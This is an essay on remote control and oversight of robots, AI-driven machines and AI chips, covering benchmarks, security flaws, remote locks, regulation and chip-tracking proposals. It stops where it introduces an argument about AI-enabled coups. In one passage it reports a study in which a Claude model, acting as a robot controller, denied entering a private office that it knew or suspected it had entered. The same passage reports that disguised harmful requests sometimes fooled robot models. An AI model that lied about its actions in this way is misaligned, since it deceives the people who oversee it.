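A conventional factory arm repeats a fixed path. A technician guides it through a series of positions, the controller stores them, and the arm then returns to each one to within a fraction of a millimetre, thousands of times a day. If a bracket lies three centimetres from its usual place, the gripper misses it. Some arms have a camera that corrects for this, but an engineer still has to program every task. The arm usually works inside a fence, and opening the gate stops it.

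Many general-purpose robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in pictures and words and produces movements. Given an instruction such as "put the watering can on the shelf", the software converts the instruction, the camera images and the current angles of the robot's joints into numbers. The network uses these to calculate the next short stretch of movement, often about a second long, as a series of target positions for each joint. Controllers in the motors follow the targets, correcting themselves hundreds of times a second. The robot then takes new pictures and calculates the next stretch. If the can slips, the new pictures show it on the floor and the robot can reach for it again.

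This is a nested control loop like the boiler's, and it depends just as much on measurement. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test of general-purpose language models in which testers removed feedback on how far each movement had missed its target. The success rate fell from 90 to 80 per cent, and the average time per task rose from 32.5 minutes to 58.

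Developers teach a robot a task such as gripping a watering can by training a model on recordings rather than writing rules. To make the recordings, a person operates the robot remotely through the same task hundreds of times, according to a roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The roboticist had expected inserting a key to require a sense of touch, but robots learned to do it from video alone.

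Google DeepMind (2026) divides control of a robot between two models. A reasoning model processes conversation with people and plans tasks that last several minutes, and a vision-language-action model controls the robot's movements. Developers can use the reasoning model through Google's online service, so a robot that depends on it has to send pictures of its surroundings to Google and can't plan if the connection fails. DeepMind also offers a smaller action model that runs on the robot itself.

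Anthropic found that general language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that developers had already trained to move the robot.

Learned movement also makes safety fences less useful. An engineer can measure how far a fixed path reaches and build a fence around it, but nobody can list every movement a learned model might produce. If the robot works among people, its owner has to limit its speed, force and the area it can enter, preferably with equipment the model can't override.

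### What robots can do in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model so far. DeepMind had tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), humanoid robots made by the American company Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. It reported a success rate of 96 per cent.

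If a robot tries to pick 1,000 brackets in an eight-hour shift and succeeds 96 per cent of the time, it fails 40 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. A worker who needs two minutes to correct each failure would spend 80 minutes a shift on one robot, and so could look after at most six. Using the robots could still save money, provided they detect their failures. If a robot misses one failure in ten, four missing or wrong brackets reach the line every shift.

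The 96 per cent may refer to whole containers, however, since DeepMind gave it as the success rate for the task. If each container holds ten brackets and 96 per cent of containers are correct, about 99.6 per cent of picks succeed and the robot fails only four times a shift. If the figure refers to single picks, a third of the ten-bracket containers would have a mistake.

DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long each took or how fast the line was moving. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to nearly 100 per cent. If they succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 95 to 97 per cent.

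Sorting brackets is also a narrow job. The previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, came out in July 2026, and Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists DeepMind's own results for it on a wider range of tasks, using two kinds of robot hand:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76% |
| Picking things up from a table | 68% |
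| Picking things up from the floor | 46% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Handling a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The two light bulb tasks use the same objects and much the same motion, but screwing a bulb in requires the robot to line up the thread first. A high score on one task is therefore weak evidence of success on a similar one. 凤凰网 reported that Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved success rates by 30 to 100 per cent, depending on the type of task. If those are relative improvements, a success rate of 36 per cent would rise to between 47 and 72 per cent.

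Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised ten tasks five times each and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

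GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in every episode of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor, and walking, which every other model also passed every time. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none managed to leave any laundry in the washing machine.

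These results may soon be out of date. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control software, tracks five benchmarks. Between August and November 2026, the share of tasks that the best software completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent. In the year before that, it rose only from 17 to 25 per cent. General language models now hold the top two places in the ranking, ahead of software designed for robots. But Playground notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real machines remain unsolved.

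Cost is another obstacle. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a real two-armed robot and chose and handled the right object 90 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control code. Each attempt cost about $5, so a shift of 1,000 picks would cost about $5,000, far more than a worker's wages. Smaller models trained for a particular robot are therefore likely to do most of this work for now.

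A more capable robot can also do more harm with a bad decision. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models six everyday scenarios, first in writing and then as the controllers of a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. As controllers, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often robots would fail in a home. But the results are good evidence that written safety tests can't replace tests of the model controlling a robot.

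People may also trick a robot into doing harm. DeepMind published a test with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for its earlier robot reasoning model, according to 凤凰网. A failure rate of 0.5 per cent is still too high if the robot is holding something dangerous and the attacker can keep trying, which is another reason to enforce limits on speed and force outside the model.

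### A factory that can run for weeks unattended

Some factories ran with very few workers long before these models existed. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has run a plant near Mount Fuji with the lights off since 2001. Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield reported in *Business 2.0* in 2003 that robots there built about 50 other robots a day and could work without supervision for up to 30 days. The robots could follow fixed programs because machines delivered every part in a known position. General-purpose robots could extend this kind of production to factories where the parts and products change too often for an engineer to program every step.

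FANUC makes the robots, their controllers and much of the software, so in its own plant it can see the production data and decide when to update programs without relying on an outside supplier. A carmaker that buys the same robots depends more on FANUC. FANUC sells a service, Zero Down Time, that collects data from customers' robots over a network and warns the customers when a part is wearing out. General Motors has connected thousands of robots to it. The carmaker avoids stoppages, and FANUC learns how its robots are running in customers' factories.

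Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected machines a right to the data those machines generate. The maker can use the non-personal data only under a contract with the user. But the maker can write that permission into its standard terms, and a factory that has already installed 500 of its robots has little leverage to refuse.

Factory managers usually choose when to update conventional robots, and they can try new software on one machine first. This matters because changing one arm's timing by a fraction of a second can make it collide with another. If the robot depends on a model hosted by its supplier, the supplier can change how the robot behaves without anyone at the factory installing anything. A careful buyer would insist on a fixed version of the model and the right to test its replacement.

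Staff can still do some things by hand, but they could not take over production. A technician can use a handheld control panel to move a jammed arm slowly, one joint at a time, while holding down a switch that stops the arm when released. Technicians can also clear a blockage, replace a gripper and restart the line. If building a robot by hand took ten hours, however, matching 50 robots a day would require more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts, and a factory designed to run unattended doesn't employ them. A power plant can often fall back on manual control, but a factory like FANUC's would mostly have to stop.

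### What robots record and send

A robot vacuum cleaner needs a map of the home, which many models build with a camera or a laser. The map can show how many bedrooms there are, and the cleaning log can show when the house is usually empty. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that pictures taken by test versions of the Roomba, including one of a woman on a toilet, had ended up in private groups on social media. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent the pictures to a contractor whose workers labelled them for training AI, and some of the workers shared them. iRobot said the people testing these machines had agreed to be recorded, but they probably didn't expect strangers to discuss the pictures.

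Humanoid robots carry more sensors and can enter more rooms. In September 2025 researchers examined the Unitree G1 and found that it sent data to servers in China every 300 seconds, or 288 times a day, without notifying the user. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) says the data covered the robot's physical condition, its environment and the state of its software. The program that fetched updates could also receive commands.

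In *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter account of the same work, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) called the robot a "covert surveillance node" and argued that the transfers violated EU data protection law. They also showed that an AI agent running on the robot could search for weaknesses in other computers and prepare an attack. But regular status reports are much less intrusive than live video from someone's home, and a maker has ordinary reasons to want them, such as spotting a failing battery. One of the researchers works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, but the three also called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which is a stronger criticism of the rest of the industry than of Unitree. Unitree's clearest fault is its failure to tell users, because a hospital or laboratory can't decide whether to accept a connection it doesn't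 know about.

After researchers also published a way to take over its robots by Bluetooth, Unitree said in late September 2025 that it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates soon. Researchers have found more problems since then. In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme showed how someone within Bluetooth range could take full control of the research version of the G1 without a password, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that nobody had yet verified which version of the robot's software fixed the problem.

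An attacker who uses Bluetooth has to be near each robot, but one who breaks into a manufacturer's servers may reach every robot the company has sold. Weaknesses in vacuum cleaners from Shark, an American brand, were closer to the server attack, because they let people control machines in other people's homes. Modern Robotics & A.I. rates the practical risk to most British households as small, and recommends installing updates and keeping robots on a separate Wi-Fi network. A separate network stops a hijacked vacuum cleaner from attacking the household's laptops, but doesn't stop it from filming inside the home.

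A robot that processes its pictures on board and sends out only a fault code would reveal far less. A factory can enforce this by blocking all other traffic from its robots. Doing so would also show which functions need the internet. Few households have the skill to do the same, so home robots need safe default settings.

### The harvesters stolen from Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership, CNN reported. Some of the machines were taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the dealership tracked them to a village by satellite positioning. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that someone had locked them remotely. CNN's main source was an unnamed local businessman, and it is unclear whether the dealership or Deere sent the command. The businessman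 said the thieves were looking for ways around the lock and could still sell the machines for parts.

This result pleased most people outside Russia, but the writer Cory Doctorow pointed out that the maker, a government or a hacker could use the same function to disable a farmer's own harvester. Even a two-week lock during harvest may cost a farmer much of a year's income.

Makers also have commercial reasons to misuse such control. In 2023 Polish security researchers reported that trains built by Newag contained code that stopped them from starting after time in a competitor's workshop. Newag denied responsibility and sued the researchers. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere for allegedly using its repair software to keep farmers dependent on authorised dealers. Both makers allegedly used software to control machines they had already sold, though neither case involved remote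 commands.

A maker can also disable machines by going out of business. In December 2024 Embodied, an American start-up, announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $800 companion robot for children, would stop working without the company's servers. It later released software that let owners run the robot without the servers.

The owner of a stolen machine should decide whether to lock it remotely, because the owner knows whether it has been stolen. The maker could carry out the order after checking the owner's identity, and keep a record that the owner could inspect. An owner in an occupied town may be unable to send the order, but could name someone elsewhere in advance to do so. The maker should not be able to lock a machine on its own initiative over an unpaid bill or an unauthorised repair. It could go to court, like any other creditor. A government that wanted to disable a privately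 owned machine should also need a court order. The lock should take effect only when the machine is parked, because a harvester that stops on a railway crossing endangers others.

A daily limit on how many machines can be locked would also help. The dealer in Melitopol lost 27 machines, and all of them could still have been locked in one day under a cap of 100 a day without outside approval. If an intruder took over a system with 100,000 connected machines, locking them all would take 1,000 days under the same cap. The maker would have to enforce the cap with separate equipment, because an intruder who controlled the main server could otherwise remove it.

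### Europe's Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers new machines sold in the EU, from industrial robots to combine harvesters. A remote connection must not create a dangerous situation, and safety controls must withstand foreseeable malicious attacks. The machine must keep a log of changes to its safety software for five years. If a mobile machine drives itself, a supervisor must be able to stop it remotely when the risks require it.

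Makers can check their own compliance for most machines, but they must involve an outside body if the safety functions depend on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A humanoid that uses a learned model to pick brackets but has conventional equipment to stop it near people would probably avoid this requirement. As with power plants, this gives makers a sensible incentive to keep AI out of the safety system. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stops learning before the maker sells it, and such a model can still make mistakes.

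The regulation deals with injuries, so it barely covers what a robot records. It also excludes many household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment, probably including most robot vacuum cleaners. Data protection law applies to personal data from those machines. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, will require makers of connected products to provide security updates.

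Remote disabling also largely falls outside the regulation, because safety law usually treats a stopped machine as safe. A farmer whose harvester was disabled would have to rely on the contract of sale and on consumer or competition law, which may not provide compensation until long after the crop has rotted.

### When stopping is dangerous

Technical standards give more detail on how machines should stop. The international standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways:

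- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must use category 0 or 1, and under a related standard, ISO 13850, it must override all other functions. Releasing the button must not restart the machine.

These rules suit an arm bolted to the floor. A humanoid robot needs power to balance, so if the power is cut immediately, the heavy machine can fall on the person who pressed the button. A controlled stop could let it put down its load and crouch first, but that takes time and depends on software that may have caused the emergency. In 2025 an international working group was developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively. Until such a standard is in use, keeping people a body's length away from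 a walking robot is probably the most reliable protection.

Emergency stop standards are written for a person who is nearby and can see the danger. They don't specify who may stop a thousand robots remotely from another country, or whether a hospital can refuse to have its robots stopped. An emergency stop on the robot should work even if an intruder controls its main computer, so it needs its own wiring. A remote stop is convenient for a supervisor but adds another command that an intruder could send.

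### The American ban on new foreign robots

In May 2025, members of a US House committee on China asked the administration to investigate the Chinese robot maker Unitree and consider restricting it. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, added advanced robots made in any foreign country to its list of products that threaten national security (Miller, 2026, *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*). The same decision covered power inverters.

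The ban stops companies from importing or selling new models. *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned. Here's why* (2026) reports that the ban's definition of a robot includes machines that vacuum floors, mow lawns and clean pools. The FCC argued that foreign entities could use the robots' sensors to collect sensitive data, and that foreign suppliers could disrupt the American economy by withholding products. The argument about data fits the findings about the G1 quite well. The argument about supply applies to almost any import, and a sudden ban can itself leave buyers without a supplier.

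Like Europe's restriction on Chinese inverters, the US ban on foreign robots also guards against harmful future updates. But it treats a German or Japanese robot like a Chinese one, though the governments involved pose very different risks. According to *US Is Banning Foreign Robots* (2026), the ban exempts models already approved and machines already bought. Americans can therefore keep using a G1 with an unfixed flaw, and shops can keep selling older approved models.

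The current ban leaves an American company free to collect the same data from its robots and to switch them off. Moving a factory to Ohio would not fix a badly designed server either. A rule covering all makers could require them to disclose what their robots send, keep the robots working without the maker's servers where possible, and ensure that only someone the owner has authorised can lock a robot remotely. Security agencies could still exclude particular high-risk suppliers.

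## AI chips that report their location or can be switched off

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Some lawmakers and researchers want to add a remote connection to these chips, because they see remote monitoring and control as ways to govern AI. A manufacturer's remote connection was the source of the danger with buses, solar inverters and robots.

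Chips that report their location or can be switched off are mainly meant to enforce American export rules, which bar China from buying the most advanced chips, and to let countries check whether their rivals are keeping to a future treaty on AI. Chips suit both purposes because only a few companies can make them, whereas anyone can copy software. But whoever received the reports would learn about other people's data centres, and whoever could switch off the chips would have power over how those data centres operate. If Washington could stop chips in Europe, it would have much the same power over European data centres that the European Commission fears Beijing has over solar farms.

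### Measuring location by signal delay

Each advanced AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. To check a chip's location, a "landmark" server in a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

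Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. A slow reply proves little, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy, so the server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

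A fast reply can prove that a chip is not in a particular place. The island of Hainan, in southern China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need nearly 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. A reply in 10 milliseconds rules Hainan out. Radio and laser links through the air can carry signals about 50 per cent faster than fibre, but even at that speed, a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server.

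Nearby borders make it harder to tell which country a chip is in. A chip that replies to the Singapore server in one millisecond is within 100 km, but it could be in Singapore or across the strait in Malaysia. The Chinese coast is about 180 km from Taipei, so a server in Taipei could rule out mainland China only if the reply took less than about 1.8 milliseconds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that using several servers helps, because each reply limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

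Estimates of the accuracy of location checks differ. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks, says they can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). According to TechSpot, Tim Fist, a former engineer, told reporters that they would identify the country. Both could be right, since accuracy depends on how close the servers are to the chip. A single server can place a chip within 80 km of itself only if the chip's reply arrives within 0.8 milliseconds.

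The checks would be cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Even $12.5 million is roughly the price of a few hundred advanced chips. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

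### Chips that do not answer

A chip in a warehouse or a smuggler's crate can't reply to a server. An operator may also manipulate network delays or take over one of the servers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest running location checks continuously as a first test and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the group filled a site with non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A replica has no secret key, so it would have failed a location check. The operator could have claimed that the machines were switched off, but an inspector on site could have asked staff to turn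 them on.

The export agency could also check for smuggling by picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If 5 per cent of a site's chips are missing, the chance that 60 random requests all miss them is 0.95 to the power of 60, or just under 5 per cent. Sixty requests would therefore expose the smuggling about 95 per cent of the time, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000.

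Avellar and Grunewald argue that such requests would be a small burden because data centres already replace chips that fail. They cite a study of 1,056 chips that found a replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips replaces 450 a year, and another 60 removals would add about 13 per cent to that work. But a site with 10,000 chips replaces only 45 a year, so the same 60 removals would more than double its workload.

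All these methods check only chips that someone has already recorded. International nuclear inspectors once concentrated on facilities that countries had declared, so they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. A treaty on AI would face the same problem with chips that a country made itself and never declared. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as electricity use or satellite images, to know where to look.

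### From voluntary reports to remote disabling

The proposals range from a service that owners can choose to use to a command that would stop their chips:

| Proposal | What it would tell or allow | Who would get the information or control |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary location reports | Roughly where the chips are running | The owner, and the manufacturer if it runs the service |
| Mandatory location checks | Whether a chip is in a permitted country | The exporter or manufacturer, which reports failed checks to the government |
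| Usage reports | How much computing goes to research, training or customers | An auditor, a regulator or the public |
| Licences that expire | Chips stop or slow down unless someone renews their permission | Whoever issues the licences |
| Remote disabling | A command stops the chips at once | Whoever can send a valid command |

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Honest companies can use its reports to show that they have kept their chips, but smugglers will not sign up because the tool is voluntary.

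Even if the check were mandatory, the landmark server could report to the government only whether each chip had passed, without giving the data centre's address. This privacy would matter to a country that runs military or intelligence work on American chips.

Usage reports would reveal far more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of all its computing work, recording the type of work and the chip-hours used, and publish totals. In the paper's example, if the companies agreed to slow down, the share of computing used to make models more capable might fall from 66 to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's computing, a company with a million chips could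 still hide the work of 60,000.

If a chip needs a licence that expires, the issuer can stop the chip by not renewing the licence. Suppose each licence lasts 90 days and the issuer renews it every 30. A smuggled chip would stop within 90 days of its last renewal. If the licensing system broke down, there would be at least 60 days to repair it before honest owners' chips stopped. Shorter licences would stop smuggled chips sooner but leave less time to fix a fault or challenge a refusal in court.

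Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster now plans a bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

Remote disabling acts fastest, so it leaves the least time to correct a mistake. An intruder able to send valid commands could stop data centres around the world within minutes, cutting off the hospitals, banks and other customers that rent computing there. Remotely locking a stolen harvester affects one farm, but disabling a single AI chip may affect thousands of people besides its owner.

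### The Chip Security Act

Location checks are the part of this range closest to becoming law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual US defence bill, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote on it within days. According to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), it takes language from three earlier bills:

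- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to guard against the smuggling of exported chips.

The defence bill still has to pass both chambers, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In early December, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the chip measures needed, agreed to include them.

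The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department can choose from about four kinds of mechanism, including signal-based location checks and periodic audits, so a chip might never have to report its location. Rehman also objects that periodic audits need not be random, so operators could know when to expect them and prepare.

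The deadlines are long for a technology that changes this quickly. The 2025 version allowed 180 days for basic mechanisms. Under the March version, the department can also take two years to study stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, so the stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about 2030.

The bill's supporters say that location checks would not create a way to switch chips off. This is true of the checks themselves, since a chip can reply to a server without accepting commands from it. However, CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the stronger mechanisms considered under the earlier version could include throttling, or slowing a chip down. The March version says that the department "may" require stronger mechanisms, where the earlier one said "shall". Critics therefore have some reason to worry that the checks could lead to remote control later, but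 the bill does not require it.

The main argument for location checks is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has no systematic way to find out where chips are after a sale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says BIS's limited resources have made smuggling almost impossible to stop. Chips can pass through several distributors and resellers in different countries. Any of them may forge the paperwork, but a reply signed by the chip itself is much harder to forge.

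The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could implement them. Nvidia did not respond to questions about this. The company's own tool also suggests that basic location checks are feasible, but nobody has shown that they work reliably on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat.

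Both sides have money at stake. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* quotes an NBC News report that six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments support the bill. These companies could gain business from it. Mills (2026) reported in September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that Nvidia and its rival AMD had lobbied the White House to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions.

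### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

A location check doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing from a data centre in Malaysia, and every chip there will correctly report that it is in Malaysia. Chinese companies have used such rentals to access chips they couldn't import.

A new rule from BIS (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers based in the United States are exempt,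 but the exporter must report the sale.

The defence bill would add to this by making the Commerce Department license remote use of AI chips, according to CFi.CN's *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026).

Data centres will have to know their customers well to comply. A Chinese company could rent chips through a third-country subsidiary that appears to belong to someone else, or split its work between many small accounts. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking company records for hidden owners and auditing how much computing power each customer receives. Data centres may catch a company that suddenly rents 10,000 chips this way, but they will find it hard to detect the same number split evenly among 100 companies.

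The rule is more targeted than a remote switch, because a data centre can refuse one customer and keep serving the rest. It also leaves evidence that a court can examine. But it gives the US government influence over whom a Malaysian company may serve in Malaysia, and it will exclude some customers with ordinary commercial uses for AI.

### Nvidia's objection and China's suspicion

In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a statement rejecting secret access and kill switches in the company's chips. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in 1993 that gave investigators a way to read private messages. Researchers soon found flaws in Clipper.

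Reber accepted software that the user controls, such as a service that finds a lost phone. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites this distinction to argue that location checks would be acceptable, because the chip's owner would control the software. That argument is weak for mandatory checks, because a smuggler would turn off the software if doing so had no consequences. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act therefore requires companies to tell BIS when a check can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when the owner refuses to answer.

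Nvidia also had a commercial reason to issue its statement, because China had just questioned its products. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

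The regulator may have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, but its concern had some basis. The EU restricts Chinese inverters because of a similar fear, and members of Congress propose that chips be made unable to start without a licence. In July 2026, when American lawmakers added the three measures to the defence bill, Beijing also objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

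### Requiring several parties to agree

Some researchers want to make remote control of AI chips safer by splitting it among several parties. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues discussed chips that would need approval from several parties before carrying out risky training. A 2025 proposal by James Petrie and colleagues would put a secure processor beside each chip, in a tamper-resistant case, and let several parties jointly update the rules it enforces. These designs are still proposals, and nobody knows whether a government that owned the chips and had years to work on them could defeat the protections.

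The protection that shared keys provide depends on whether chips keep running or stop when the key holders disagree. Suppose the United States and China each hold a key. If both must agree before a chip can be disabled, neither can shut down the other's data centres alone, but a country that breaks a treaty can keep its chips running by refusing to sign. If chips instead need a licence that both countries must agree to renew, either country can shut down all the chips by withholding its signature.

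Neutral parties could also hold keys. For example, if disabling a chip takes any four of five keyholders, a country that breaks the treaty can't block a penalty alone, and no three keyholders can impose one. If chips instead needed four signatures to keep running, two refusals would stop them. A good system might therefore let chips run by default and require broad agreement to stop them.

The keyholders also have to be independent. Five American companies would provide little protection against an order from the US government, since a court or an agency could compel them all. And if Nvidia alone could change the software that checks the signatures, it could remove the requirement for them in an update. Any shared system would need the keyholders to approve updates too, after independent engineers had inspected the code.

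### How much leverage chips provide

Controls on chips are more effective if a capable AI model needs a huge number of chips. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, weakens that assumption. It reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

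An H100 chip can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At 40 per cent of that speed, a company would need about 29,000 of them to complete 10^26 operations in 100 days. They would use roughly 40 megawatts, so the site would be hard to hide. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year, about 3,200 chips would be enough after two years. A site that uses 4 or 5 megawatts is much easier to disguise as an ordinary data centre.

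backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that Anthropic's most powerful models may still have taken more than 10^26 operations, since its figure covers only "most" of them. The objection is strongest against treaties that monitor only the largest clusters. Anthropic itself now recommends that rules for large developers apply from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold it had previously supported, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

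Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory needs chips for the many experiments that precede a successful model, and then to run the model, which may take only a few chips for one copy but a great many for a million copies at once. Limiting a country's access to chips may therefore slow its research and restrict how widely it can use AI, even if the country can still train one capable model.

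A treaty that covered only the best-known companies would miss much of the world's AI computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories together probably use less than half of it. Checking every exported chip would cover more of the rest, but not the chips that China makes for itself.

American leverage also depends on other countries continuing to buy American chips. A location check gives most buyers little reason to stop, because a company in Singapore loses almost nothing by proving that its chips are in Singapore. A remote switch controlled by the US government would give them a much stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, even slower ones. Like the American sanctions on Chinese surveillance companies, it would encourage its targets to find other suppliers, and customers elsewhere might do the same after the first large shutdown.

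## The argument that machines could remove the need for human cooperation

A remote switch on AI chips would mainly give one country power over data centres in another. Some researchers worry more about what rulers could do to their own citizens if machines took over the work of soldiers, police and officials. The most detailed version of this argument is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI.

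### The argument and a case from 1920

The argument has five steps:

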